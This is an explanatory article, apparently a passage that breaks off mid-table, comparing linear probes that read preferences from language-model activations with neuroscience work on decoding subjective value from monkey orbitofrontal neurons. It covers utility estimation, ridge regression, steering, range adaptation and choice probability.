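# Reading a Language Model's Values and Predicting Its Choices with Linear Probes, Compared with Value Decoding in Monkey Orbitofrontal Cortex

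## What does it mean to decode a value from a brain or a language model?

Value decoding means estimating how much an agent values an option from measurements of activity inside the agent. Neuroscientists record a monkey's neurons while it chooses between drinks, then use the recordings to calculate how much each drink is worth to it. Since 2025, researchers have applied a similar method to language models, the programs behind chatbots. In both cases, researchers check the estimate against the agent's choices, because they need a measure of value that does not come from the recorded activity.

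### From choices to utilities

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from an agent's choices, while a stated preference is one that the agent reports when asked. Monkeys can't report their preferences, so researchers have to infer them from choices. The distinction is less clear for language models, because their choices and reports are both text. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two described states of the world they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The states ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The paper classes the answers as stated preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) had a model choose which of two tasks to complete, which is closer to a monkey picking a juice and drinking it.

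An agent's choices define a ranking only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold, a utility function can assign each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) explains that no such function exists when transitivity fails. For example, if someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no three numbers fit those choices.

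Many different sets of numbers fit the same ranking. Suppose a monkey prefers grape juice to apple juice and apple juice to water. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe its choices, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The claim that grape juice is worth fifty times as much as apple juice is therefore meaningless. Economists call a utility "ordinal" if it represents only the order of preferences.

To give the gaps between values a meaning, an experimenter needs choices that involve different quantities or gambles. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai use the example of a customer who is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate ice cream and two of vanilla. The two options have equal value for that customer, and if value is proportional to quantity, vanilla scoops can serve as the unit for both flavours. Gambles can measure value without assuming proportionality. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal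 Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) found that on one day a monkey treated a certain 0.76 ml of juice as equal to an even chance of 0.1 ml or 1.2 ml. If 0.1 ml has a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then under expected utility theory 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5, the average of the two. They then used gambles with 0.76 ml as one outcome to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and further gambles to fill in the utility curve. Such choices determine the curve's shape, but its zero point and unit remain arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

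For language models, researchers usually infer the spacing between options' utilities from inconsistency in the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues put each question to a model 20 times, ten in each order of the options, and counted how often each option won. They then fitted a random utility model, in which each option's utility has a random part. Other things equal, an option that wins 99% of the time lies further above its rival than one that wins 60% of the time. The size of the gap depends on the distribution assumed for the random part, and they assumed a bell curve.

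### Neurons and activations

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Its neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which researchers can count using an electrode beside the cell. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. In experiments where monkeys chose between juices, the firing rates of many OFC neurons varied with the subjective value of one of the juices on offer, whether that juice appeared on the left or the right of the screen. The 2017 paper *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes the relation as linear: within a given set of offers, equal steps in value correspond to equal steps in firing rate. A single neuron's rate is an unreliable measure of value because it fluctuates even when the offers stay the same, so researchers combine the rates of many neurons. The rates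 of n neurons at one moment form a list of n numbers called the population activity. The 2023 paper *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value signals outside the OFC, in the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and the mediodorsal thalamus.

A language model also produces lists of numbers. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, using information from earlier tokens, and adds the update to that token's vector. This running vector is the residual stream, and its state at a given layer and token is an activation. An activation in a modern model has thousands of coordinates. Because every token's vector draws on the preceding text, the activation at the end of a task description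 can carry information about the whole task. Gilg and colleagues therefore took their activations at the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of the user's message.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) calls a single coordinate of such a vector a "neuron", but a coordinate is only loosely comparable to a cell. Unlike a cell's firing rate, a coordinate can be negative. It also has essentially the same value each time the model processes the same text, whereas a cell's firing rate varies across presentations of the same offer.

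### The linear decoder

The tool that turns either list into an estimate of value is a weighted sum:

v = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x is the recorded activity, w is a list of weights, one for each neuron or coordinate, b is a constant and v is the decoded value. Neuroscientists call this a linear decoder, and machine-learning researchers call it a linear probe. In an invented example with three neurons, two juices and b = −1, the experimenter presents each juice alone and records each neuron's firing rate in spikes per second.

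| | Weight | Rate for apple juice | Rate for grape juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.1 | 8 | 12 |

For apple juice the decoded value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 − 1 = 3.8. For grape juice it is 3 − 2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2. The decoder ranks apple juice higher, although two of the three neurons fire more for grape. Neuron 2 has a negative weight because it fires less as value rises, as some real OFC cells do. The constant b does not affect comparisons between options. The arithmetic is the same for a language model, with three coordinates of an activation in place of the firing rates.

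A monkey in a choice experiment usually sees both offers at once, so researchers have to decode two values from one recording. They can do this because different neurons track the values of different juices, and a separate set of weights can decode each value. Gilg and colleagues avoided this problem when fitting their probe by running the model on each task separately.

The weights come from data. A researcher takes options whose utilities are already known from choices, records the activity for each, and looks for the weights that bring the decoded values close to the utilities. Ordinary least squares would minimise the sum of squared errors. With thousands of coordinates this goes wrong: once there are as many coordinates as options, some set of weights will generally match every utility exactly, even if the utilities are random numbers. Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights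 and minimises

Σᵢ (uᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

where uᵢ is the utility of option i, xᵢ is the activity recorded for it, and α sets the size of the charge. If two coordinates are near copies of each other, least squares may give them weights of 50 and −49 to exploit a tiny difference between them. Ridge regression gives each about 0.5.

The penalty reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, so the probe must be tested on options that were not used to fit it. Gilg and colleagues divided 6,000 tasks into 4,000 for fitting the weights, 1,000 for choosing α and 1,000 for the test. They also measured the test utilities in a separate run of choices, so that chance variation in one run could not inflate the probe's score. The kind of data held out matters as much as the amount. When Mazeika and colleagues checked whether utilities describe a model's choices, they held out comparisons,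 so an option in a held-out comparison could still have appeared in other pairs. Holding out whole options is a harder test. Gilg and colleagues also held out whole topics, fitting a probe on 13 topics and testing it on a fourteenth. This is harder still, because the probe can no longer rely on having learnt that the model likes, say, mathematics.

Two scores recur in this work. The correlation r measures how closely decoded values and utilities follow a straight line across options. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relation. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred option has the higher decoded value, and guessing gives 50%. It depends only on the order of the options, so a ranking is enough to compute it. The correlation also depends on the spacing of the utilities, and therefore on the assumptions used to estimate them.

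Correlation and pairwise accuracy can disagree badly. Suppose four options have utilities of −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1, and a decoder returns −1.9, −2.1, 2.1 and 1.9. The correlation is 0.995, but the decoder orders two of the six pairs wrongly, for an accuracy of 67%. If the two low options were harmful tasks and the two high ones harmless, the decoder would separate harmful from harmless tasks but get the preference within each group wrong. A high correlation across a very mixed set of options is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a decoder can rank similar options.

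### Readout, prediction and causation

"The brain encodes value" and "the model has a preference vector" can each stand for three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that a ranking can be read out, meaning that decoded values for held-out options agree with the utilities. This shows that the activity contains information about value or about something correlated with value. For example, a probe might succeed by detecting a task's topic if the model prefers some topics to others.

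A stronger claim is that the readout predicts choices. When one option is worth much more than the other, this adds little, because anyone who knows the agent's ranking can already guess what it will pick. Near-indifference choices are a better test. The options are almost equal in value, and the agent sometimes picks one and sometimes the other when offered the same pair. The ranking doesn't help predict these choices, so a decoder that still does better than chance must be using something about the activity on that particular occasion.

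The strongest claim is that the signal causes the choice, and testing it requires an intervention. Researchers can pass a current through brain tissue, or change a model's activations by adding a chosen direction (steering) or removing one (ablation). In the three-neuron example, adding ten times the weights to the grape-juice activity raises its decoded value by 10 × (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 3, from 1.2 to 4.2, which is above the 3.8 of apple juice. This rise follows from the arithmetic, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the agent now chooses grape juice, because the decision may not depend on the activity that the decoder uses.

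Neuroscientists gathered evidence on the OFC in roughly this order. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, from 2020, cites work on monkeys in which groups of OFC neurons encoded values, trial-by-trial fluctuations in neuronal activity correlated with variation in choice, and suitable electrical stimulation biased or disrupted decisions. Gilg and colleagues set similar tests for their probe, requiring it to predict utilities and steer choices. They also required the decoded value of a task to change when the model's evaluation of it changes, for example because a prompt has given the model a different character. This last test is a demanding form of the readout claim because the task's wording stays fixed, so a probe that detects only its topic should fail.

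### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between probes and monkeys comes from a single remark by Mazeika and colleagues. They trained linear probes to predict utilities from activations, called the result "similar to what has been observed in other species" and cited Stauffer and colleagues. The remark appears in both the February 2025 preprint and the version for that year's NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

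The cited paper connects utility with dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and does not study the OFC or the value of offers. Stauffer and colleagues recorded 83 of these neurons in two monkeys. Dopamine neurons respond to prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. After measuring each monkey's utility curve with gambles, the team gave the animals 0.15 ml more juice than expected at three points along the curve. The response was about twice as large in the middle, where the curve is steepest, as near either end (effect sizes of 1.4 against 0.7 and 0.6). The neurons thus reflected marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more juice. The team deliberately made these recordings in a task without choices, because an animal's expectation is hard to define while it is weighing two offers. They correlated the responses with the utility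 curve and did not fit a decoder to rank options.

The citation supports the general point that a utility measured from choices can have a counterpart in neural activity, but it is not a precedent for reading out a ranking of options, much less for predicting or changing a choice. The two kinds of utility also do not match exactly. Marginal utility is the slope of a curve, and a slope is meaningful only if the distances between utilities are meaningful, not just their order. Mazeika and colleagues first introduce utility as an ordering and then use the random utility model to give it a spacing.

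When Xu and colleagues call some coordinates of a language model "value neurons", they cite recordings from the OFC, including a 2006 study by Padoa-Schioppa and the neuroscientist John Assad. But their "value" is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer. This probability can be high for a problem that the model would never pick, so it is closer to confidence than to preference. The nearest biological counterpart to a probe of preferences is the offer value signal in the OFC, which tracks how much a monkey wants a particular juice when it has to choose.

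## How are the values of offers found in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex?

Neuroscientists first work out from a monkey's choices how much it values each juice, then look for OFC neurons whose firing varies with those values. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad did both in a 2006 experiment, and many later studies use variations on their task.

### Measuring one juice in units of another

The monkey fixes its gaze on the centre of a screen. Two offers appear, one on each side, with coloured symbols showing the type and amount of juice. After a delay of one to two seconds, the monkey looks at the offer it wants and receives that juice. The amounts and sides vary unpredictably from trial to trial. Juice A is defined as the one the monkey prefers when the amounts are equal, so the experimenter has to find out how much B must be offered before the monkey chooses it over A.

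The lecture slides of Padoa-Schioppa (2010), *Choices, Values and Neurons*, include a session in which A was water and B was a low-sugar Kool-Aid. He plotted the share of trials on which the monkey chose B against the ratio of B to A, and fitted an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The curve crossed 50% at a ratio of 4.1. At this indifference point, the monkey is as likely to take 4.1 units of B as one unit of A. One common formula for such a curve is

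P(B) = 1 / (1 + (ρ·q_A / q_B)^η)

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, ρ is the value of A in units of B, and η sets the steepness. When q_B equals ρ·q_A, the probability of choosing B is one half. With ρ = 4.1 and an invented steepness of 4, the monkey would take three units of B over one of A on 22% of trials, four units on 48% and six units on 82%. A larger η means more consistent choices.

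If value is proportional to amount, every offer in the session has a value in units of B. The last two columns below assume that the monkey always takes the more valuable offer.

| Offer | Value of A | Value of B | Chosen juice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A alone | 4.1 | 0 | A | 4.1 |
| 2A or 1B | 8.2 | 1 | A | 8.2 |
| 1A or 1B | 4.1 | 1 | A | 4.1 |
| 1A or 2B | 4.1 | 2 | A | 4.1 |
| 1A or 3B | 4.1 | 3 | A | 4.1 |
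| 1A or 4B | 4.1 | 4 | A | 4.1 |
| 1A or 6B | 4.1 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 1A or 10B | 4.1 | 10 | B | 10 |
| 3B alone | 0 | 3 | B | 3 |

The figure of 4.1 applies to one monkey, one pair of juices and one session, so researchers measure it again in each session. Monkeys also sometimes choose the less valuable offer. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Aldo Rustichini and colleagues found that they did so on an average of 8.7% of trials, with a range from 0 to 23% across sessions.

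### Matching neurons to values

The researchers next average each neuron's firing rate over trials of the same type. A trial type is an offer together with the monkey's choice, so "1A or 3B, took A" and "1A or 3B, took B" count separately. They also divide each trial into time windows, because a neuron may follow one quantity when the offers appear and another when the juice arrives. For each neuron and window they fit a straight line,

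firing rate = a + b × (candidate variable),

and repeat this for many candidates, such as the value of A on offer or the value of whatever the monkey chose. A candidate explains the response if the slope b differs reliably from zero. The best candidate is the one with the highest R², the share of the variation in firing that the line accounts for.

Some of the candidate variables are correlated. In the table, for instance, the value of B and the chosen value both peak at ten units of B, so a neuron that follows one will partly correlate with the other. Rustichini and colleagues therefore selected variables in steps. They picked the variable that was the best fit for the most responses, set aside every response it explained, and repeated the search on the rest. They dropped any variable that added less than 5%.

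Analyses of this kind yield three groups of cells:

- Offer value cells follow the value of one juice on offer. The rate of an offer value B cell tracks the third column of the table, whichever juice the monkey takes.
- Chosen value cells follow the last column and respond alike to equal values of A and B.
- Chosen juice cells have one rate when the monkey takes A and another when it takes B, regardless of the amount.

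Trials on which the monkey departs from its usual choice help to separate the three groups of cells. If it takes 3B when it usually takes 1A, an offer value B cell fires as it does on other trials with 3B. A chosen value cell fires at its rate for a value of 3 instead of 4.1, the value of 1A, and a chosen juice cell switches to its B rate. Neuroscientists who use this scheme regard the offer value cells as the main input to the decision and the other two groups as representing its outcome.

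A monkey that wants the juice on the left also prepares to look left. If an experiment always put the better juice on the left, a neuron that fires before leftward eye movements, and fires more when the reward is large, would correlate with value. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad ruled out this explanation by shuffling which juice appeared on which side. Because the value signals did not depend on position or eye movement, they concluded that monkeys choose between goods and only afterwards select an action. This independence also simplifies decoding, since a decoder can use the same weights to read the value of grape juice on either side.

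The description "the value of B" fits only some cells in some tasks, because the juice does not always define the value a cell follows. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports recordings from 786 OFC neurons in two monkeys, with offers that differed in both juice and action cost. Responses again typically did not depend on location. Some neurons followed the value of a particular juice, but others followed the value of the high-cost or the low-cost offer, whichever juice it contained.

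Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also checked whether a cell's response to one juice depends on the other juice on offer. They offered three juices in all three pairings and recorded 557 neurons. The slides show an offer value cell for juice C that responded the same way whether the alternative was A or B. Padoa-Schioppa suggests that this independence may explain why choices are transitive. If 1A is worth 3B and 1B is worth 2C, then 1A should be worth 6C. The three exchange rates could conflict if the value of C depended on which juice it was paired with.

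### Testing whether the value is subjective

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue against the usual conclusion from such recordings, that OFC neurons encode value. The firing of many OFC neurons does correlate with subjective value as researchers estimate it in a particular task, but this need not mean that the neurons' function is to encode value. The experiments below test whether the firing follows the monkey's preferences or something physical, such as the amount of liquid, but they do not settle what the neurons are for.

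Comparing slopes tests whether a chosen value cell follows subjective value or only volume. If it follows subjective value, its firing rate should rise more steeply per unit of A than per unit of B, by the factor that the monkey's choices imply, whereas a response to volume alone would give equal slopes. For one cell in Padoa-Schioppa's slides, the ratio of slopes was 3.0 ± 1.4, and the monkey's choices gave a relative value of 3.2. The two agree, although the estimate from a single cell is rough.

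Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) devised a stricter test in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*. Each option was a bundle of two juices whose amounts varied independently. In one case, a monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and a bundle of 0.3 ml of blackcurrant and 0.3 ml of grape, so it would give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. When bundles are plotted with one juice on each axis, those the monkey values equally lie on an indifference curve, and those on curves farther from the origin are worth more to it.

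A neuron that follows subjective value should respond alike to all bundles on the same curve, whatever they contain. Its response should also change steadily from one curve to the next, even when the better bundle contains less of one juice. The team required each neuron to pass three statistical tests of this pattern. When the alternative was an empty bundle, 325 neurons responded during the task, and 139 of them (43%) passed all three. Another 68 were sensitive to both juices but responded differently to bundles that the monkey valued equally, so a neuron can combine information about several rewards without representing their overall value.

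In one of the three tests, a neuron passed if the team detected no significant difference in its responses along a curve, so noise might have hidden a small difference. The team argues that the same test was sensitive enough to detect differences between curves. They also fitted a linear classifier, a decoder that sorts activity into two categories, to the responses of neurons that had passed. It distinguished bundles on different curves more than 80% of the time and performed at chance for bundles on the same curve. The chance result is partly due to selection, because the team had chosen those neurons for responding alike along a curve, but the same pattern appeared with unselected neurons.

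A monkey that keeps drinking loses interest in some juices faster than in others, and its choices shift accordingly. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) found that OFC responses followed these unequal declines. The juices' volume and sweetness stayed the same, so they cannot explain the change in responses.

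### Reading value from a mixed population

Stauffer and colleagues used gambles to put a monkey's values on a numerical scale, which is valid only if the monkey's choices satisfy the continuity axiom. Suppose a monkey prefers a large reward to a medium one and the medium one to a small one. The axiom requires some probability p at which the monkey is indifferent between getting the medium reward for certain and a gamble that gives the large reward with probability p and the small one otherwise. Without such a p, the medium reward's value could not be placed on a scale set by the other two. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* reports that monkeys' choices satisfied the axiom across the range of rewards and probabilities tested.

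Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2023), in *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals*, applied the same tests to OFC neurons. The value signals of individual neurons varied widely and mostly did not match the animal's choices, but the population's combined signal matched them well. An invented example shows how this can happen. The monkey is indifferent between the gamble and the certain reward at p = 0.5. Two neurons each fire at 10 + 10p spikes per second for the gamble, but for the certain reward one fires at 13 and the other at 17. The first neuron responds equally to the two options at p = 0.3 and the second at p = 0.7. Their summed rates are 20 + 20p for the gamble and 30 for the certain reward, which are equal at p = 0.5, the monkey's indifference point.

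Given this result, recovering the monkey's valuation may require a decoder that combines the activity of many neurons. The amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, also carries a value signal, and *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* extends the test to neurons there.

*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) challenged the division of OFC neurons into three groups. Two monkeys saw offers of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. They accepted an offer by holding their gaze on a point for 4 seconds (6.5 for the second animal) and rejected it by looking away. The researchers recorded 68 units in one monkey and 342 in the other. Each unit was either a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals the electrode could not separate.

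For each unit, they fitted the firing rate to three variables at once: the size of the offer, the choice to accept or reject it, and the expected reward, which equals the offer size if the offer is accepted and zero if it is rejected. The coefficients followed a bell curve. If the units were specialists, most would have had a coefficient near zero for any given variable and a few would have had a large one. Units responded to two or more variables about as often as they would if each variable's coefficients were assigned to units independently.

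The groups of neurons reported earlier may partly result from the method, because an analysis that assigns each response to the single variable that fits it best will sort neurons into groups even if many of them respond to several variables. But Kimmel and colleagues offered only one kind of reward, so their task could not show whether different cells specialise in different juices.

A decoder can work without cells that each specialize in one variable. Kimmel and colleagues multiplied each unit's firing rate by its coefficient for offer size and added up the results. They did the same for choice and expected reward, after adjusting the three sets of weights to be orthogonal. Each sum changed mainly with its own variable. The offer-size signal appeared soon after the offer and did not differ between accepted and rejected offers. It reflected the value of an offer rather than the number of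 icons on the screen, since a single purple icon worth eight drops produced a response similar to that for eight yellow icons.

The first offer-size signal had vanished by 1.5 seconds, but information about offer size persisted in a different combination of units. Weights fitted to the moment when the offer appears would largely miss this later information. The choice signal emerged at about 2 seconds, after the monkeys had made most of their rejections.

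### Range adaptation

A neuron's firing rate has a ceiling, and OFC neurons use most of their available range whether the best offer of the session is modest or large. This rescaling is called range adaptation. Padoa-Schioppa describes it with the formula

firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V / ΔV

where c₀ is the baseline rate, Δ is the neuron's range of activity, V is the value of the offer and ΔV is the range of values in the current session. Take a neuron with a baseline of 5 spikes per second and an activity range of 20. When values run from 0 to 2, an offer worth 2 produces 25 spikes per second. When values run from 0 to 10, the same offer produces 9. Padoa-Schioppa compared 937 offer value responses from sessions with value ranges between 2 and 10 and found no significant difference in the range of firing.

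Adaptation creates a puzzle for any theory in which the brain compares raw firing rates. Rustichini and colleagues give an example in which a monkey is offered 0 to 2 units of juice A and 0 to 5 units of juice B. One unit of A puts the A neurons halfway up their firing range, and 2.5 units of B do the same for the B neurons, so under such a theory the monkey should be indifferent between the two. If the largest offer of B doubles to 10 units, the B neurons reach the halfway point at 5 units, and the monkey should demand twice as much B for the same amount of A.

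The team tested this prediction in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. The relative value in one half of a session was on average 1.006 times that in the other, instead of changing by the predicted factor of two. Something downstream of the offer value neurons must therefore correct for the adaptation, and the team proposes that the connections from these neurons change in strength along with the range.

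Even if the brain undoes the rescaling, Rustichini and colleagues argue that the rescaling reduces errors. Firing is noisy, and when a given difference in value produces a larger difference in firing, noise is less likely to reverse the choice. They proved that for linear neurons, full adaptation gives the highest expected payoff in their model of the decision. The model also predicts more consistent choices when the range of values is narrow, and in both of their monkeys the choice curve tended to be steeper in such sessions (correlations between steepness and range of −0.41 and −0.26). *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (Brochard and Daunizeau, 2024) reports a related result: range adaptation emerged in artificial neural networks when the units were given a limited range of response and a mechanism to reduce the resulting loss of information.

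An experimenter's decoder lacks this correction unless someone adds it. A decoder fitted in the narrow session above would map 25 spikes per second to a value of 2, but in the wide session the same neuron fires at that rate for an offer worth 10. The decoded values still preserve the order of the offers within each session, but they can't be compared between sessions until the experimenter rescales them.

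### Is firing linear in value?

A linear decoder works best if each neuron's firing rate rises or falls linearly with value. Rustichini and colleagues point out that earlier researchers identified offer value cells by testing only linear variables, which favoured linear cells. They repeated the selection with curved and step-shaped alternatives. Linear offer value still explained more than a step function or a curve matched to how often each amount appeared. A slightly curved function was the best fit for more responses than a straight line, but the two did not differ significantly in overall explanatory power.

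Researchers directly measured the curvature of 447 offer value responses and found that some curved upward and others downward, with a small but statistically significant curvature on average. They call the coding "quasi-linear". This curvature does little harm to a decoder, because opposite curves can cancel in a weighted sum, and any mild curvature that remains will distort the spacing of the decoded values without changing their order.

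Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, found a more troublesome departure from linearity. Two monkeys chose between a certain amount of water and a 50% chance of another amount, while the team recorded 101 neurons in the medial OFC, the part nearest the midline. Between a quarter and a third of the neurons, depending on the phase of the trial, fired more as one option improved and less as the other did. The best description of their firing was divisive normalization:

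R = R_max × (β + EV₁) / (σ + EV₁ + EV₂)

Here EV₁ and EV₂ are the expected values (amount times probability) of the two options, and R_max, β and σ are constants fitted to each neuron. Typical values were about 20 spikes per second for R_max, 80 microlitres for β and 90 for σ. With these constants, when the first option is worth 120 microlitres, the neuron fires 14.8 spikes per second if the second is worth 60, but only 8.9 if the second is worth 240. A decoder that treated this neuron's firing rate as a measure of the first option alone would therefore give that option a lower value when only the second option had changed.

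This formula fitted the responses better than both a simple difference between the two values and a version of range adaptation, and it accounted for 40% of the variance in the neurons' average responses. It fitted poorly when only one option could yield a reward. The result conflicts less directly with that of Rustichini and colleagues than it seems to, because the two studies analysed different kinds of neurons. Yamada and colleagues compared the formulas on neurons already selected for responding to both options in opposite directions. Rustichini and colleagues recorded in the central OFC and analysed neurons that followed a single juice. Each description can be correct for the neurons it was based on, and a decoder that uses both kinds has to allow for the competing offer.

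Even if neurons' responses changed linearly with value, one set of weights might not suit every offer. Fine, Hayden and colleagues (2023) compared responses to risky and safe options in five brain regions of male macaques. They detected no overlap between the codes for risky and safe options, even when the monkeys' choices showed that the options had the same subjective value. A linear transformation connects the two codes, so a brain area or an experimenter could convert one into the other. But weights fitted only to safe offers would give poor estimates of the value of risky ones.

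## How well does decoded activity predict what a monkey will choose?

Decoded OFC activity predicts choices between equally valuable offers better than chance, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. A single neuron's activity barely helps predict these choices, and researchers found a clear relation only when they combined many neurons recorded at the same time. Even a decoder trained directly on monkeys' choices made errors on decisions the monkeys found easy.

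### Why equal offers are the hard test

In the session described earlier, one unit of juice A is worth 4.1 units of juice B, and the choice curve has a steepness of 4. Someone who sees only the screen can predict that the monkey will take ten units of B over one of A, and will be right 97% of the time. When the offer is four units of B against one of A, the best guess is A, which is right only 52% of the time. A decoder can beat this observer only by detecting something that varies between trials with the same offer.

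The value signal itself might vary in this way. If the decision depends on the neurons that respond to juice B, the monkey should be slightly more likely to take B on trials when those neurons signal a slightly higher value than usual. The neuroscientist William Newsome and his colleagues had found such a link in monkeys that judged which way a field of dots was moving. When the motion was ambiguous, the monkeys' answers varied, and fluctuations in single motion-sensitive neurons accounted for some of that variation.

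### Choice probability

Choice probability is the usual measure of how well a cell's firing predicts the choice when the offer stays the same. Suppose a monkey faces the same near-indifferent offer six times and takes juice A three times and juice B three times. A cell that encodes the value of B fires at 9, 12 and 14 spikes per second on the trials where the monkey takes B, and at 8, 11 and 13 on the trials where it takes A. There are nine ways to pair a B trial with an A trial, and the rate is higher on the B trial in six of them, so the choice probability is 6/9, or 0.67. A value of 0.5 means that the cell's fluctuations carry no information about the choice, and a value of 1 means that they separate the two outcomes perfectly. For a cell that fires less as the value of B rises, researchers subtract the result from 1, so a number above 0.5 always means that a stronger value signal goes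 with choosing B.

Researchers calculate choice probability separately for each pair of offers and then average the results. A cell that encodes the value of B fires more for six units than for three, and the monkey also chooses B more often when offered six. Mixing these trials would make the cell seem to predict the choice even if fluctuations in its firing were unrelated to the choice.

### Single neurons predict almost nothing

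Padoa-Schioppa applied the near-indifference test to the OFC in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (2013). Near-indifference choices correlated with the activity of chosen juice cells before the offers appeared but, to his surprise, did not reflect fluctuations in the activity of offer value cells, the presumed input to the decision. After the offers appeared, the activity of chosen juice cells reflected how difficult the decision was, but it did not look like a race to a threshold, in which the signals for the two options climb until one reaches a fixed level and determines the choice.

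Activity before the offers is largely left over from the previous trial, according to Conen's 2018 doctoral thesis from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, *Correlated Variability and Adaptation in Orbitofrontal Cortex during Economic Choice*. Monkeys are mildly biased towards the juice they chose last time, which is called choice hysteresis. On average, the effect is equivalent to multiplying the amount of that juice by 1.161. With the choice curve above, a monkey offered four units of B or one of A would choose B on 62% of trials if it had just taken B, but on only 33% if it had just taken A. An observer who remembered the last choice could therefore predict the next one considerably better than chance without recording any neurons. The offer value cells did not reflect hysteresis, so it must affect the decision in some other way.

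In *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* (2015), Katherine Conen and Padoa-Schioppa reanalyzed offer value cells from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's juice experiments. Across 229 cells, the mean choice probability in the half-second after the offers appeared was 0.513 (standard error 0.007), which was not significantly different from 0.5 (p = 0.08). In an earlier, shorter window, from 150 to 400 milliseconds, the mean was 0.507.

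If firing rates follow bell curves of equal width, the average choice probability of 0.513 would let an observer guess individual near-indifference choices correctly about 51% of the time. Cells whose firing distinguished values more reliably also tended to have higher choice probabilities (r = 0.20), as one would expect if these cells had more influence on the decision.

### What a low choice probability means

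Conen and Padoa-Schioppa argued that a low choice probability doesn't mean offer value cells contribute little to the decision, because choice probability depends on the activity of neighbouring neurons as well as on the neuron's own contribution.

Their argument uses a linear model of the decision. Each neuron's activity φᵢ has a readout weight ωᵢ, which sets how much it influences the outcome, and the brain computes

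D = ω₁φ₁ + ω₂φ₂ + … + ωₙφₙ

The monkey takes one juice if D is positive and the other if D is negative. This has the same form as an experimenter's linear decoder, except that the weights belong to the brain and nobody can measure them directly. The computational neuroscientist Ralf Haefner and his colleagues had shown in 2013 that, in this model, the choice probability of neuron k is approximately

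CPₖ ≈ 0.5 + (√2/π) × (Cω)ₖ / √(Cₖₖ · ωᵀCω)

where C is the matrix of covariances between the neurons' fluctuations and ω is the list of weights. The fraction on the right is simply the correlation between the fluctuations of neuron k and those of D. Since √2/π is about 0.45, a neuron whose fluctuations have a correlation of 0.03 with the decision variable will have a choice probability of about 0.513.

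In a large population, that correlation has to be small unless neurons fluctuate together. For example, if 10,000 neurons have equal weights, half supporting juice A and half supporting juice B, and all fluctuate independently, each has a correlation of only 0.01 with D and a choice probability of 0.505, even though together they completely determine the choice. If instead the fluctuations of any two neurons supporting the same juice have a correlation of 0.01, and those of neurons supporting different juices are uncorrelated, the choice probability rises to 0.53. With a correlation of 0.1 between neurons supporting the same juice, it reaches 0.60. Fluctuations shared equally by both sides would not raise the choice probability, because they cancel when the brain compares the two.

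These shared fluctuations are called noise correlations, and in the OFC they are small. Conen reports an average of 0.019 across 3,439 pairs of simultaneously recorded cells, while many studies of sensory areas have found values between 0.1 and 0.25. Pairs on the same electrode averaged 0.054, and pairs at least a millimetre apart averaged 0.008. The correlations were generally higher between cells that supported the same choice, a pattern needed for choice probability to rise above 0.5.

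Conen and Padoa-Schioppa then used the formula to calculate the choice probabilities these correlations should produce in a simulated population of 10,000 offer value cells. They used two estimates of the typical noise correlation, a low one from pairs of distant cells and a higher one that included some neighbouring cells.

| Assumed readout | Low noise correlation | Higher noise correlation |
|---|---|---|
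| Equal weights | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| Equal weights plus hysteresis | 0.519 | 0.534 |
| Statistically optimal weights | 0.502 | 0.502 |

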